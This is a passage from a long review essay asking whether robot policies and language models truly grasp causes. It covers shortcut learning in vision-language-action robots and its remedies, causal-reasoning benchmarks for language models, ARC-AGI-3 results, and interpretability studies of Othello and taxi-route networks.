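Gerigk and colleagues propose a remedy called *task scrubbing*. During training, a small extra network is trained to identify the task from the policy's image features, and the layers that produce those features are trained to make it fail. The features therefore keep changing, which makes them an unreliable guide to the task compared with the words. The remedy worked less well for π0.5. In one of its three training runs, the policy still followed the camera about 90% of the time, and π0.5's average success in the original pairing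 fell from 66% to 45%.

They found the same problem with other cues. In a second simulator, one task always had a brown background and the other a white one. π0 succeeded in 94% of trials with the original pairing and in none after the backgrounds were swapped. Task scrubbing raised success after the swap to 62%. On a physical robot, one task always had a purple cup on the left in front of a blue towel, and the other had a green cup on the right with no towel. A variant of SmolVLA with a different vision-language model followed these cues instead of the instruction in every swapped trial, but with task scrubbing it always followed the instruction. When only the cup's colour matched the task, the same variant followed that cue in 17.5% of swapped trials. These real-robot results come from one training run per condition, so the exact percentages may not be reliable, but a change from 0% to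 100% is hard to attribute to chance.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar camera test, in which an ordinary policy never succeeded after the swap. Its "shortcut degree", which measures from 0 to 1 how far it does the task that the view suggests, was 0.73. Also training the policy to predict features of future images left success at zero and lowered the shortcut degree only to 0.65. Success rose to 44% and the shortcut degree fell to 0.06 when the policy was trained to predict features that stay the same across changes in viewpoint, lighting or background. Also removing details of viewpoint, lighting and background from the policy's features of the current image raised success to 58%.

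A policy can learn to predict how a scene will develop and still do the wrong task. In tests on a physical robot after a swap of viewpoints and target colours, the full method raised success from 29.7% to 80.2%, but a version without future prediction reached 83.3%. Future prediction did help by about 5 points when other visual conditions changed.

Kim and colleagues sensibly warn that the same visual detail can be irrelevant in one task and essential in another. A parcel robot should ignore the colour of a box when it chooses a belt, but not when someone asks it to separate the brown boxes for recycling. A policy trained to ignore colour altogether could not do the second task.

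### Changed verbs, distractors and empty grippers

Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 on three correlations that arise naturally in successful demonstrations. The object the person wants usually fills the wrist camera's view, each object tends to go with one verb, and the robot always lifts after closing its gripper.

To break the first, they held another object near the wrist camera. To break the second, they set up the scene for one task and asked for another with the same object, such as moving a stapler instead of pressing it. To break the third, they made the gripper close on nothing. They ran the second set of tests in simulation and the others on a physical robot.

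| Test | π0.5 | π0.5 with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the object near the wrist camera when told to take another | 68% | 20% |
| Picks up that object when told to | 88% | 90% |
| Carries out the new verb | 36% | 71% |
| Carries out the old verb instead | 52% | 19% |
| Lifts after closing on nothing | 82% | 24% |
| Lifts when holding an object | 94% | 92% |

The second and last rows matter because a policy could avoid distractors by not using the camera, or avoid empty lifts by never lifting. When Liu and colleagues removed the wrist camera, the robot chose the distractor only 12% of the time, but found the named object in 48% of trials, and its success on ordinary tasks fell from 42% to 26%.

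Their remedy has three parts. They edit objects into the wrist camera's images without changing what the robot should do. They write more detailed captions for the recordings. They add 200 recordings of random movements and 200 of failed attempts, split into short clips, each labelled with what actually happens in it. Each part mainly reduces one of the failures. The edited images alone reduced how often the policy chose a distractor from 68% to 36%, and the extra recordings alone reduced empty lifts from 82% to 44%. Without the detailed captions, the policy still used the old verb in 43% of trials. With all three parts, success on 50 ordinary pick-and-place cases rose from 42% to 84%.

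A robot lifting an empty gripper is the clearest case of information missing from the data. If every recording shows a successful grasp, a policy can predict the lift perfectly from the gripper closing, without checking whether it holds anything. Replacing the random and failed recordings with an equal amount of successful ones left the rate of empty lifts at 80%. Even with both the random and failed recordings added, the robot doesn't learn to try again, because none of them shows a recovery.

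These results also show that one failure doesn't prove a policy has learned no causal dependence. The original π0.5 lifted an empty gripper 82% of the time, so its decision to lift hardly depended on whether it held anything. Yet it picked up the named object in 88% of the trials in which that object was the target. A reasonable but narrow claim would be that it can pick out the object named in the instruction, at the level of whole objects, as long as nothing else is close to the wrist camera.

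### Unfamiliar surroundings on a real robot

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested a physical robot arm on four simple tasks, such as moving a tennis ball from a yellow plate to a blue one. Averaged over the tasks, π0.5 succeeded 71.0% of the time in familiar surroundings and 23.5% in unfamiliar ones. On the tennis ball task, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. With their remedy, the average success rate was 90.8% in familiar surroundings and 75.8% in unfamiliar ones.

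The remedy compares what the policy would do with and without the instruction. Let **v** be the movement it computes with the instruction and **u** the one it computes with the instruction hidden. The method finds the part of **v** that doesn't point along **u**,

**v**⊥ = **v** − (**v**·**u** / |**u**|²) **u**,

and uses **v** + γ**v**⊥ in place of **v**, with γ set to 2. This strengthens whatever the instruction contributes. A second step removes from the network's internal features the patterns that are strongest when the instruction is hidden.

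Zhang, Wu and colleagues correctly describe this as a causal intervention, but it changes the policy's input, not the objects. The gain in unfamiliar surroundings is large and useful. It is evidence that the policy follows instructions better and is less affected by distractions, but we can't infer from it that the policy has a better grasp of mechanics.

### Heavier objects and harder physics

Tests that change the physics are much rarer. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) made familiar containers 8 to 25 times heavier, as if someone had filled them. For closed containers, only the instruction revealed the change. For example, "the milk" became "the full carton of milk", and the carton's mass rose from 32 to 309 grams. For mugs and bowls, the instruction stayed the same, but coffee or soup was visible inside.

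SmolVLA's success rate with closed containers fell from 71% to 12% when they were full. Weight doesn't seem to be the main cause, because success fell almost as far when Xu kept the mass the same and only reworded the object's name or called it empty. Across six policies, success rates were at most 8 points lower with full containers than with ones described as empty. When the contents were visible and added weight, π0.5's success rate fell from 90% to 77%. Xu didn't test visible contents at the original mass, so some of that drop may come from the new appearance.

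Success rates also can't show whether a policy adjusts to the weight, because the usual lift may be good enough for a heavy object. Xu therefore compared the first ten movements that each policy commanded after the gripper began to close, using the ratio

R = D(original, changed) / ½[D(original, original) + D(changed, changed)],

where D is the average difference between the movements in two runs. If R is about 1, the policy's lift changed no more than it would between repeated runs. Most values were between 0.97 and 1.07. SmolVLA lifted more slowly whenever the wording changed, even when the instruction described the container as empty. Two other policies lifted *faster* when they could see the contents, whereas people lift heavier objects more slowly.

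This is good evidence that the policies don't use such cues to prepare for a heavier object. It doesn't show whether they could correct the lift once the object started to slip. The policies also had little opportunity to learn the connection from LIBERO, where every object has the same density, so mass depends only on size. Where the usual lift still works, using it may not be a mistake.

In throwing, a single movement is less likely to suit every object. *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with nine throwing tasks in which the right movement depends on an object's mass, centre of mass and friction. Every current policy tested succeeded less than 3% of the time. Supplying the true physical properties helped substantially when the robot threw uniform objects at a single fixed target, so part of the problem was missing information. But throws are also hard to time,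 and a robot given an object's exact mass could still release it too late.

LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-MAX don't include changes to how things work, such as a drawer that now opens when the robot pushes it. A robot could therefore score highly on them even if it has learned just one movement for each kind of drawer.

### More data or different data?

Many researchers expect larger and more varied training sets to solve these problems. The rapid rise in LIBERO-Plus scores fits this view, although better networks and training methods may also explain it. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, provides more direct evidence. Its randomised scenes vary the textures, lighting, clutter, table height and wording. Liu and colleagues collected published scores on these scenes for policies trained with and without them:

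| | Trained with randomised scenes | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 76.8% | 46.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 1.9% |
| InternW0 | 93.0% | 68.0% |

Variety in training clearly helps with the same kind of variety in testing. Fast-WAM is a striking example, because its scores in the first column give no indication of how fragile the policy is when its training scenes are uniform.

More recordings of the same kind help much less. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of ordinary demonstrations from 125 to 1,000, π0.5's success rose from 30% to 48%. But it still chose the object near the wrist camera 66% of the time, down from 74%, and lifted an empty gripper 80% of the time, down from 86%. With their remedy, success reached 48% with 125 demonstrations and 96% with 1,000, and the larger set also cut the two failures to 14% and 18%. We would expect the smaller gain from ordinary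 demonstrations, given the argument about training loss, because extra recordings in which the scene still reveals the task don't make the instruction any more useful.

Varied training data may not be enough by itself either. Kim and colleagues trained an ordinary policy on the same artificially varied images as their own method. Both succeeded about 82% of the time on the original LIBERO tasks, but under changes of camera, lighting, background and noise, the ordinary policy averaged 38.2% and their method averaged 69.1%. Gerigk and colleagues also found wide differences between networks trained on the same data.

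A supporter of scale could reply that these training sets are tiny, and that a large enough fleet of robots would eventually record failed grasps, heavy cartons and unusual requests without anyone planning it. That seems right for events that are common in ordinary work, but it is less convincing for rare events or for conditions that never vary where the robots collect their data. Researchers could test the reply by leaving all variation of one kind, such as in the mass of objects, out of training and checking whether robots handle that variation better as the rest of the data grow.

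## What do tests of language models show?

To test a robot under new conditions, someone has to move objects or edit a simulator. Someone testing a language model can set up a new causal system in a few sentences. This makes the tests cheap and varied, but the model may already have read the answers. Researchers mainly use four kinds of test:

- In recall tests, the model answers questions about causes that people already know.
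- In calculation tests, the tester states a causal model, and the language model works out what follows from it.
- In altered-premise tests, the tester changes a fact or rule in a familiar problem and checks whether the answer changes as it should.
- In experiment tests, the language model acts on an unfamiliar system to find out what depends on what.

### Recalling known causes

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, reported that language models picked the right causal direction for 97% of a standard set of pairs, such as altitude and temperature, 13 points better than the best earlier method. The earlier methods used measurements, while the language models used the names of the variables. The models could therefore rely on what people had written about altitude, which is the point of the "causal parrots" argument. So a high score shows only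 that a model has reliable causal information about familiar things.

Models also make characteristic mistakes when asked to find causes in a passage. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveys this work. Several GPT models tended to report causes where there were none, perhaps because writers mark causal links with words like "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Some Qwen models made the opposite mistake, answering that there was too little information when the passage contained enough.

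If 80% of the event pairs in a test are causal, a model that always answers "yes" will score 80%. Zhao and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions may allow similar shortcuts, and that most questions in CRASS, a popular what-if test, cover only what would have happened if one event had not happened. Models that did well on short, simple passages did much worse on long passages when they had to judge how strongly each of several causes had contributed to an event.

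### Calculating from a stated model

Suppose we tell a language model that the supplier affects both the colour and the weight of a parcel, give it the percentages, and ask whether painting boxes brown would make them more likely to be heavy. The question contains all the information the model needs. *CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions like this, at all three of Pearl's levels. Some use made-up words for the variables, so a model can't get the answer from what it has read about suppliers or paint. GPT-4 scored 62%, compared with about 50% for random guessing, and 70% with a prompt that led it through identifying the causal diagram, writing the question in symbols and calculating the answer.

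*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which a model is told which variables are correlated and must decide whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden variables and faithfulness holds, A and B must both cause C. The 17 models tested did little better than chance. Models given extra training on such questions scored high, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

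These results are now out of date. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar found that models trained to reason step by step did much better on Corr2Cause, and that splitting the task into stages brought nearly threefold improvements over conventional methods. Models have since done much harder formal work. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Such models can probably work through a causal diagram with five variables.

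Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a model can choose the right variables and work out how they are related, because the tester supplies both. Doing so is a large part of the job for an agent at a parcel depot, which isn't given a correct causal diagram.

### When memory looks like reasoning

Suppose one model has memorised the answers to 60% of a benchmark and can work out half of the remaining problems. Another has memorised nothing and can work out 80% of the problems. Both score 80% on the benchmark, but on new problems of the same difficulty, the first scores 50% and the second still scores 80%.

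Testers use three main controls to distinguish models that reason causally from models that rely on memorisation. Renaming the variables prevents a model from using facts about them, but it may still recognise the type of problem and apply a memorised procedure. Altering the rules makes a memorised procedure give the wrong answer. Keeping the problems secret prevents a model from memorising them, though it may have been trained on very similar ones.

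*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on familiar tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 9, where the digits only go up to 8 and 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 did much worse in base 9 than in base 10, although the method of adding is the same. This is evidence that it relied partly on familiar sums, but the altered problems may also be harder, since most people would make more mistakes in base 9 too. The researchers therefore included simple questions to check that the model understood the new rule.

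A model can also be familiar with the format of a test whose questions are kept secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) discusses a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids, which models receive as grids of digits. One model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, referred to the digits by the right colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which digit stood for which colour. It had evidently seen the format in training, even if it had never seen those particular puzzles.

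### Making a change and undoing it

Writing altered problems with correct answers takes a lot of work. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a test that doesn't need an answer key. The model goes through three steps:

1. It answers a question.
2. It makes a change to the question and answers the new version.
3. It makes a second change that undoes the first, and answers again.

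A model shows *double counterfactual consistency* on a question if its first and last answers match. For example, the model might answer that a 12 kg parcel won't jam a belt with a 15 kg limit, that the parcel will jam the belt once someone adds a 6 kg brick, and that it won't after someone removes the brick. The score is the share of questions on which the first and last answers match.

Lin and colleagues tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), short computer programs (CruxEval) and competition mathematics (MATH). They compared the models' accuracy with their consistency, which required a model to give the same answer twice. Most models were more accurate than consistent on GSM8K, but generally more consistent than accurate on CruxEval. On MATH, the models did badly on both measures.

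Lin and colleagues take the GSM8K result as a sign that models have memorised the benchmark. That is plausible, but a model that had memorised nothing might show the same gap, because inventing a change and then reversing it is harder than answering the original question. In two of the paper's examples, models failed because they didn't reverse the change correctly. In another, a small Llama model went wrong at the first step by concluding that 55 is at least 63.

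The method can also improve answers. If the first and last answers differ, the model repeats the three steps until they match, which took 3.97 attempts on average. Lin and colleagues tested this on altered versions of GSM8K, using 15 random batches of 64 problems. Some problems had an extra condition that affected the answer, and others had irrelevant information. Accuracy rose substantially in most cases. The Qwen models were an exception on problems with irrelevant information, apparently because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual way of reasoning. They improved when the prompt gave instructions without examples. On altered CruxEval problems, the method helped the Llama models and harmed the others.

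Consistency has a serious weakness as a measure of causal reasoning. A model that ignores every change will answer "no jam" all three times and pass. So will one that answers "jam", "no jam", "jam" and is wrong at every step. On yes-or-no questions, random guesses match half the time. Lin and colleagues intend the measure to be independent of whether the first answer is correct, and they warn that a model trained to be consistent may just learn to repeat itself. They suggest stopping the training early, or running the steps separately so that the model can't see its first answer, though separate steps still wouldn't catch a model that ignores the changes.

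The right answer can differ from the original only in the second step, so only that step could serve as a testing intervention. Grading the answer at that step would fix the problem. A computer program could supply the correct answer for arithmetic or a stated causal model, but for other tasks someone would again have to write an answer key.

### Choosing experiments

To study causal learning in children, psychologists use a machine that lights up when certain objects, called "blickets", are placed on it. The child has to work out which objects are blickets. The machine may follow an "any" rule, where one blicket is enough to light it, or an "all" rule, where every blicket must be on it.

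In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a text version of this task. The models reliably identified "any" rules but often missed "all" rules, even when the evidence for them was equally strong. Adults have a similar bias. If an agent expects an "any" rule and the light stays off when it tries each of three objects alone, it will conclude that there are no blickets, although two objects together might turn on the light. Testing every combination would prevent this mistake, but the number of combinations grows from eight with three objects to 1,024 with ten. Asking the models to list many possible rules and eliminate those that conflicted with the evidence reduced the bias.

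Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, trained a small language model to choose better experiments. At each step, the model proposes four interventions, such as setting the variable X₂ to 1.3. ACE tries all four on a copy of the learner, carries out the best one, and trains the language model to make proposals more like the best one than the worst. In a simulated system with five variables, the median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method. In a system with 30 variables, the average error was 1.95, compared with about 5.80 for random interventions.

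The language model also learned to direct 99.8% of its interventions at the causes of variables that have more than one cause, as it should according to theory. However, Cooper and Velasquez gave the system the causal diagram in advance. In the parcel example, this would mean telling the system that weight and the motor's limit affect jams, so that it only has to learn how. Testing all four proposals also requires data from the environment, which would be expensive to collect outside a simulation.

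### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a player less help. Its turn-based games come with no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. Ordinary people can solve all the games. An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, and the main results come from games that aren't public.

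When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. As Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
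| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, while Faisal reports 81.2%. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.7% without specifying the set-up, but this score is so much higher that it almost certainly comes from the adapted set-up.

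In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* reports that these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, where OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored 48%.

The gap between the set-ups seems to come mainly from memory. If a model discovers what a lever does but doesn't write it down, it may have to discover it again. When GPT-6 Astra used little reasoning per move, it scored 17.5% on the standard set-up and 98.0% on the adapted one. The lower score therefore doesn't show that it couldn't find the rules, and a claim about what a model can learn has to specify how the model keeps track of what it has learned.

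ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the adapted set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Astra is therefore very unlikely to be searching blindly. If a game has five possible actions and takes ten moves to solve, there are almost ten million sequences to try. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need far more exploration than people even once it could solve the games.

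In its notes, Astra recorded the positions of objects, what each control did and the order of the next few moves, using a compact notation that it invented as it played. In a further set-up, it could write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is good evidence that the combined system holds and uses a model of the game, which goes beyond tracking.

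Smaller systems can do something similar. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open Qwen model, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The agent tests each guess about a game's rules with a few actions, then records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. It doesn't train on the test games, so anything it learns about a particular game must come from its own actions and notes.

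These are real results about causal learning, because the agent chooses the interventions and has to find the relevant variables itself. But ARC Prize points out that the games are small and have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals. They are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a single trial can reveal a rule.

Learning is much slower when chance is involved. Suppose a reset button clears a jam either 80% or 60% of the time, and we want to know which. If it works in 7 of 10 attempts, the probability of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second is

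(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / (0.6⁷ × 0.4³) ≈ 0.94,

so ten attempts have told us almost nothing. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether a model would recognise this and keep testing.

The scores also don't show what a model would do if a rule changed halfway through a game without warning, or if a hidden factor affected both the model's opportunities to act and the outcome. Researchers could add both to the existing games. They could also insert a false rule into a model's notes to see whether the model follows the rule or tests it.

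### Good predictions from a wrong map

A model can predict well without having found the structure behind its data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks of the kind used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always produced legal turns and valid routes to new destinations. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' answers contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

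Only a taxi's current position and destination matter for the rest of its trip. Two routes to the same corner should therefore allow the same continuations, and routes to different corners should not. When tested, a network trained on shortest routes met the first condition only about 10% of the time. Detours at just 1% of turns also reduced its success rate at giving directions from nearly 100% to 67%.

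Networks trained on random routes implied a much more accurate map and handled detours far better. This fits what Ghosh and colleagues found about random actions in demonstrations. Shortest routes leave out most of the wrong turns a driver might have to recover from.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted new ones very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. Leading language models of the time could certainly have stated Newton's law, but they also failed to apply it when given a few examples of forces.

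One reply is that a network might contain information about forces that this extra training didn't bring out. Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a more informative reply by changing how such networks learn. In *From Kepler to Newton*, they treated positions as continuous quantities and added noise to the training data, and the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of forces, as in Newton's theory. So the original failure isn't a general limit on this kind of network.

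The two solutions would predict undisturbed orbits equally well, but their predictions would differ after an intervention. Suppose a rocket briefly pushes a planet off course. A network that fits one ellipse to the planet's whole history will make bad predictions, because the old positions belong to a different orbit. A network that calculates the force from the planet's current position can still predict the planet's path from its new position and speed.

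### How far the evidence reaches

The four kinds of test support claims of very different breadth, and none of them supports a claim about causal understanding in general:

| Test | Interventions | Range | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | None during the test; the answers come from other people's experience | Causes that people have written about | Everyday events and objects |
| Calculation | The tester describes them | Whatever the stated model allows | Variables supplied by the tester |
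| Altered premises | The tester or the model changes a fact or rule | Problems close to familiar ones | Numbers, sentences or lines of code |
| Experiment | The model chooses and carries them out | Often one small system with fixed rules | Given variables, or objects and rules that the model must find |

Sceptics can accept all the scores and still doubt that they will carry over to less tidy tasks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, is impressed that Astra builds symbolic models of the games, but thinks the key unknown is how robust this ability is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This suggests that finding the goal of a small game doesn't guarantee success when goals are vague, though it isn't a failure of causal reasoning as such.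 The taxi and planet experiments give another reason to distrust good predictions on familiar data.

The case that language models have causal understanding is stronger than it was a year ago. The older explanation was that models only repeat causal facts from their training data. That can't explain near-perfect scores on unpublished games with no instructions, especially when a model needs fewer actions than people do. The taxi and planet networks also learned only from recorded sequences, whereas an agent playing a game can test its guesses and correct them.

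This evidence supports the claim that the best models of late 2026 can discover how outcomes depend on their actions in small deterministic games, at the level of objects and rules, provided that the rules stay fixed and the models can keep their reasoning between moves. Extending the claim to a parcel depot would require testing them with unreliable buttons, faulty gauges and motors that someone replaces overnight.

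## Can looking inside the agent settle the question?

The table robot and the calculating robot choose the same belt for all 126 combinations of weight and limit, so no test of those combinations can show which robot we have. Adding more combinations helps only if a table couldn't cover them, and neural networks can store a lot. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner cite work in which networks learned the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there was no rule to find. They don't think memorisation explains everything language models do, but they recommend treating it as the default hypothesis until other evidence rules it out. The theorems about robust agents don't rule out memorisation, because they concern only an agent's choices.

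Engineers can read every number inside a network, which makes it easier to study than a brain. The hard part is finding out what the numbers stand for and whether the network uses them.

### Reading, editing and swapping internal states

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes between input and output. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict some variable from those activations. Suppose a parcel robot's network has to choose a belt for each parcel, given the weights of the two items inside and the weak belt's current weight limit. If a probe can predict each new parcel's total weight from the activations in a middle layer, that layer carries information about the total.

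But the network may not use this information. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. A powerful probe might also add the two weights itself, so the total exists only in the probe.

According to Millière and Buckner, under mainstream theories an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, affects behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong about the feature. Probing tests only whether the pattern carries the information.

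To find out whether the network uses its signal for total weight, researchers can edit the activations that encode it and let the rest of the network run. If they change the signal from 12 to 17 kg while the limit is 15 kg, the robot should switch to the strong belt if the network uses the signal. But an edit may create a state that no real parcel would produce, and researchers may learn little from the response about how the network normally works.

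An *interchange intervention* reduces this problem by copying a state from another run of the same network. Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. For the parcel network, our hypothesis is that it adds the two weights and then compares the total with the limit. We can test it in three steps:

1. Run the network on a box with items of 8 and 6 kg when the limit is 10 kg. The total is 14 kg, so it chooses the strong belt. Record the state that we think holds the total.
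2. Run it on a box with items of 7 and 5 kg when the limit is 15 kg. The total is 12 kg, so it chooses the weak belt.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace its state with the recorded one.

If the hypothesis is right, the network now compares 14 with 15 and still chooses the weak belt. We then do the same with a limit of 13 kg in the second run. This time the choice should change to the strong belt, because 14 is more than 13. Together, the two swaps distinguish our hypothesis from two others:

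| Limit in the second run | Before the swap | If the state holds the total | If it holds "overloaded" | If it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kg | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| 13 kg | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |

A robot with a separate table entry for every combination of two item weights and a limit would have no state that holds the total. But a network could pass the test and still use a smaller table to compare the total with the limit, so we would need further swaps to find out how it makes that comparison.

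*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. If all 21 totals and six limits are equally common, 53% of swaps should leave the choice of belt unchanged. Swapping a state that has no effect would therefore score 53%, so a score of 60% would be poor evidence for our hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can behave perfectly on ordinary inputs and still score less than 100% on swaps. If the network's output matches the prediction on every swap, for every variable in the causal model, the model is a causal abstraction of the network.

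A large network could represent a variable in a huge number of places, so researchers often use probes to decide which states to swap. They can also train a network on the swaps, which pushes it towards the causal structure they want.

### A network that plays Othello

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, without giving it the rules or the state of the board. Its top suggestion for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. There are four possible opening moves, and when they removed every game that began with a particular one of them from the training data, the error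 rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the network's success.

The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. The best of the more flexible probes was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Flexible probes were wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the probes alone can't explain the low error on the trained one.

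To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one disc changed to a different colour. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is especially good evidence because the training games can't have included such boards.

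*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variables. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for these labels was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black and white. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations was then enough to flip a disc, and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. An evaluator could likewise probe for the wrong variable in the parcel robot that registers load fractions.

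### One board or many local rules?

The network may not work out the board as a person would, by updating it after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that this would take about 60 layers for a whole game, and the network has eight. It might instead combine many local rules, such as "if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, treat both as the opponent's". This rule is right if the opponent also has a disc at D4, but it can be wrong if D4 is empty.

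Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of games, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. Few squares are empty by then, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet edits to the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) takes evidence of brittle rules in this network to mean that its world model explains only part of its behaviour.

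Other tests support different conclusions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, which they consider much stronger evidence for a world model. Vafa and colleagues, who ran the planetary orbit experiment, also retrained Othello networks on small invented tasks whose right answer depended only on the board. The retrained networks tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike, even when the discs were in different places.

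These findings are compatible. A network can encode the board well enough to find legal moves and still rely mainly on whatever its training made most prominent when it is given a new task. A set of local rules can also produce an accurate board, and edits to that board will work however the network computed it. The dispute matters more for how wide a range of positions the network can represent accurately, because each local rule can fail in its own unusual cases.

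The training data matter too. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a network trained on random games passed tests of whether its world model was coherent, while one trained on championship games failed. Similarly, taxi networks learned a better map from random routes than from shortest routes. But Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games, so the network trained on them may have failed partly because it had less data.

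It's also risky to infer how a network uses two representations from how similar they are. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on several versions of Othello at once. For one pair of versions, the probes were only moderately similar, but a probe trained on one version edited the network's board representation in the other about as well as that version's own probe did.

### A good map and wrong turns

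The answers of the taxi networks that Vafa and colleagues tested suggested that the networks had a false map of Manhattan. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked inside the network trained on random routes and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, the activations could be used to detect, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there.

They also showed that the network used the map. When they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the network's next turn was the one leading from there to the destination. This worked in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. To check the streets, they set the position to an intersection, gave the network a turn, and measured which intersection's signal grew most. For 76.6% of streets, this was the correct next intersection.

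The network stores 4,516 intersections in overlapping patterns. On long trips, far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a different intersection can become stronger. When that happens, the network outputs a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection. In one test it made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides, and strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

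So a false map reconstructed from an agent's behaviour doesn't prove that the agent contains a false map. Nor does an accurate internal map guarantee good driving. The network has a separate signal for the direction of the destination, and when Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations. The 8.5% is still the more useful figure for a passenger, but an engineer who wants to fix the network now knows that it probably doesn't need more training on streets.

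### When the answer doesn't match the activations

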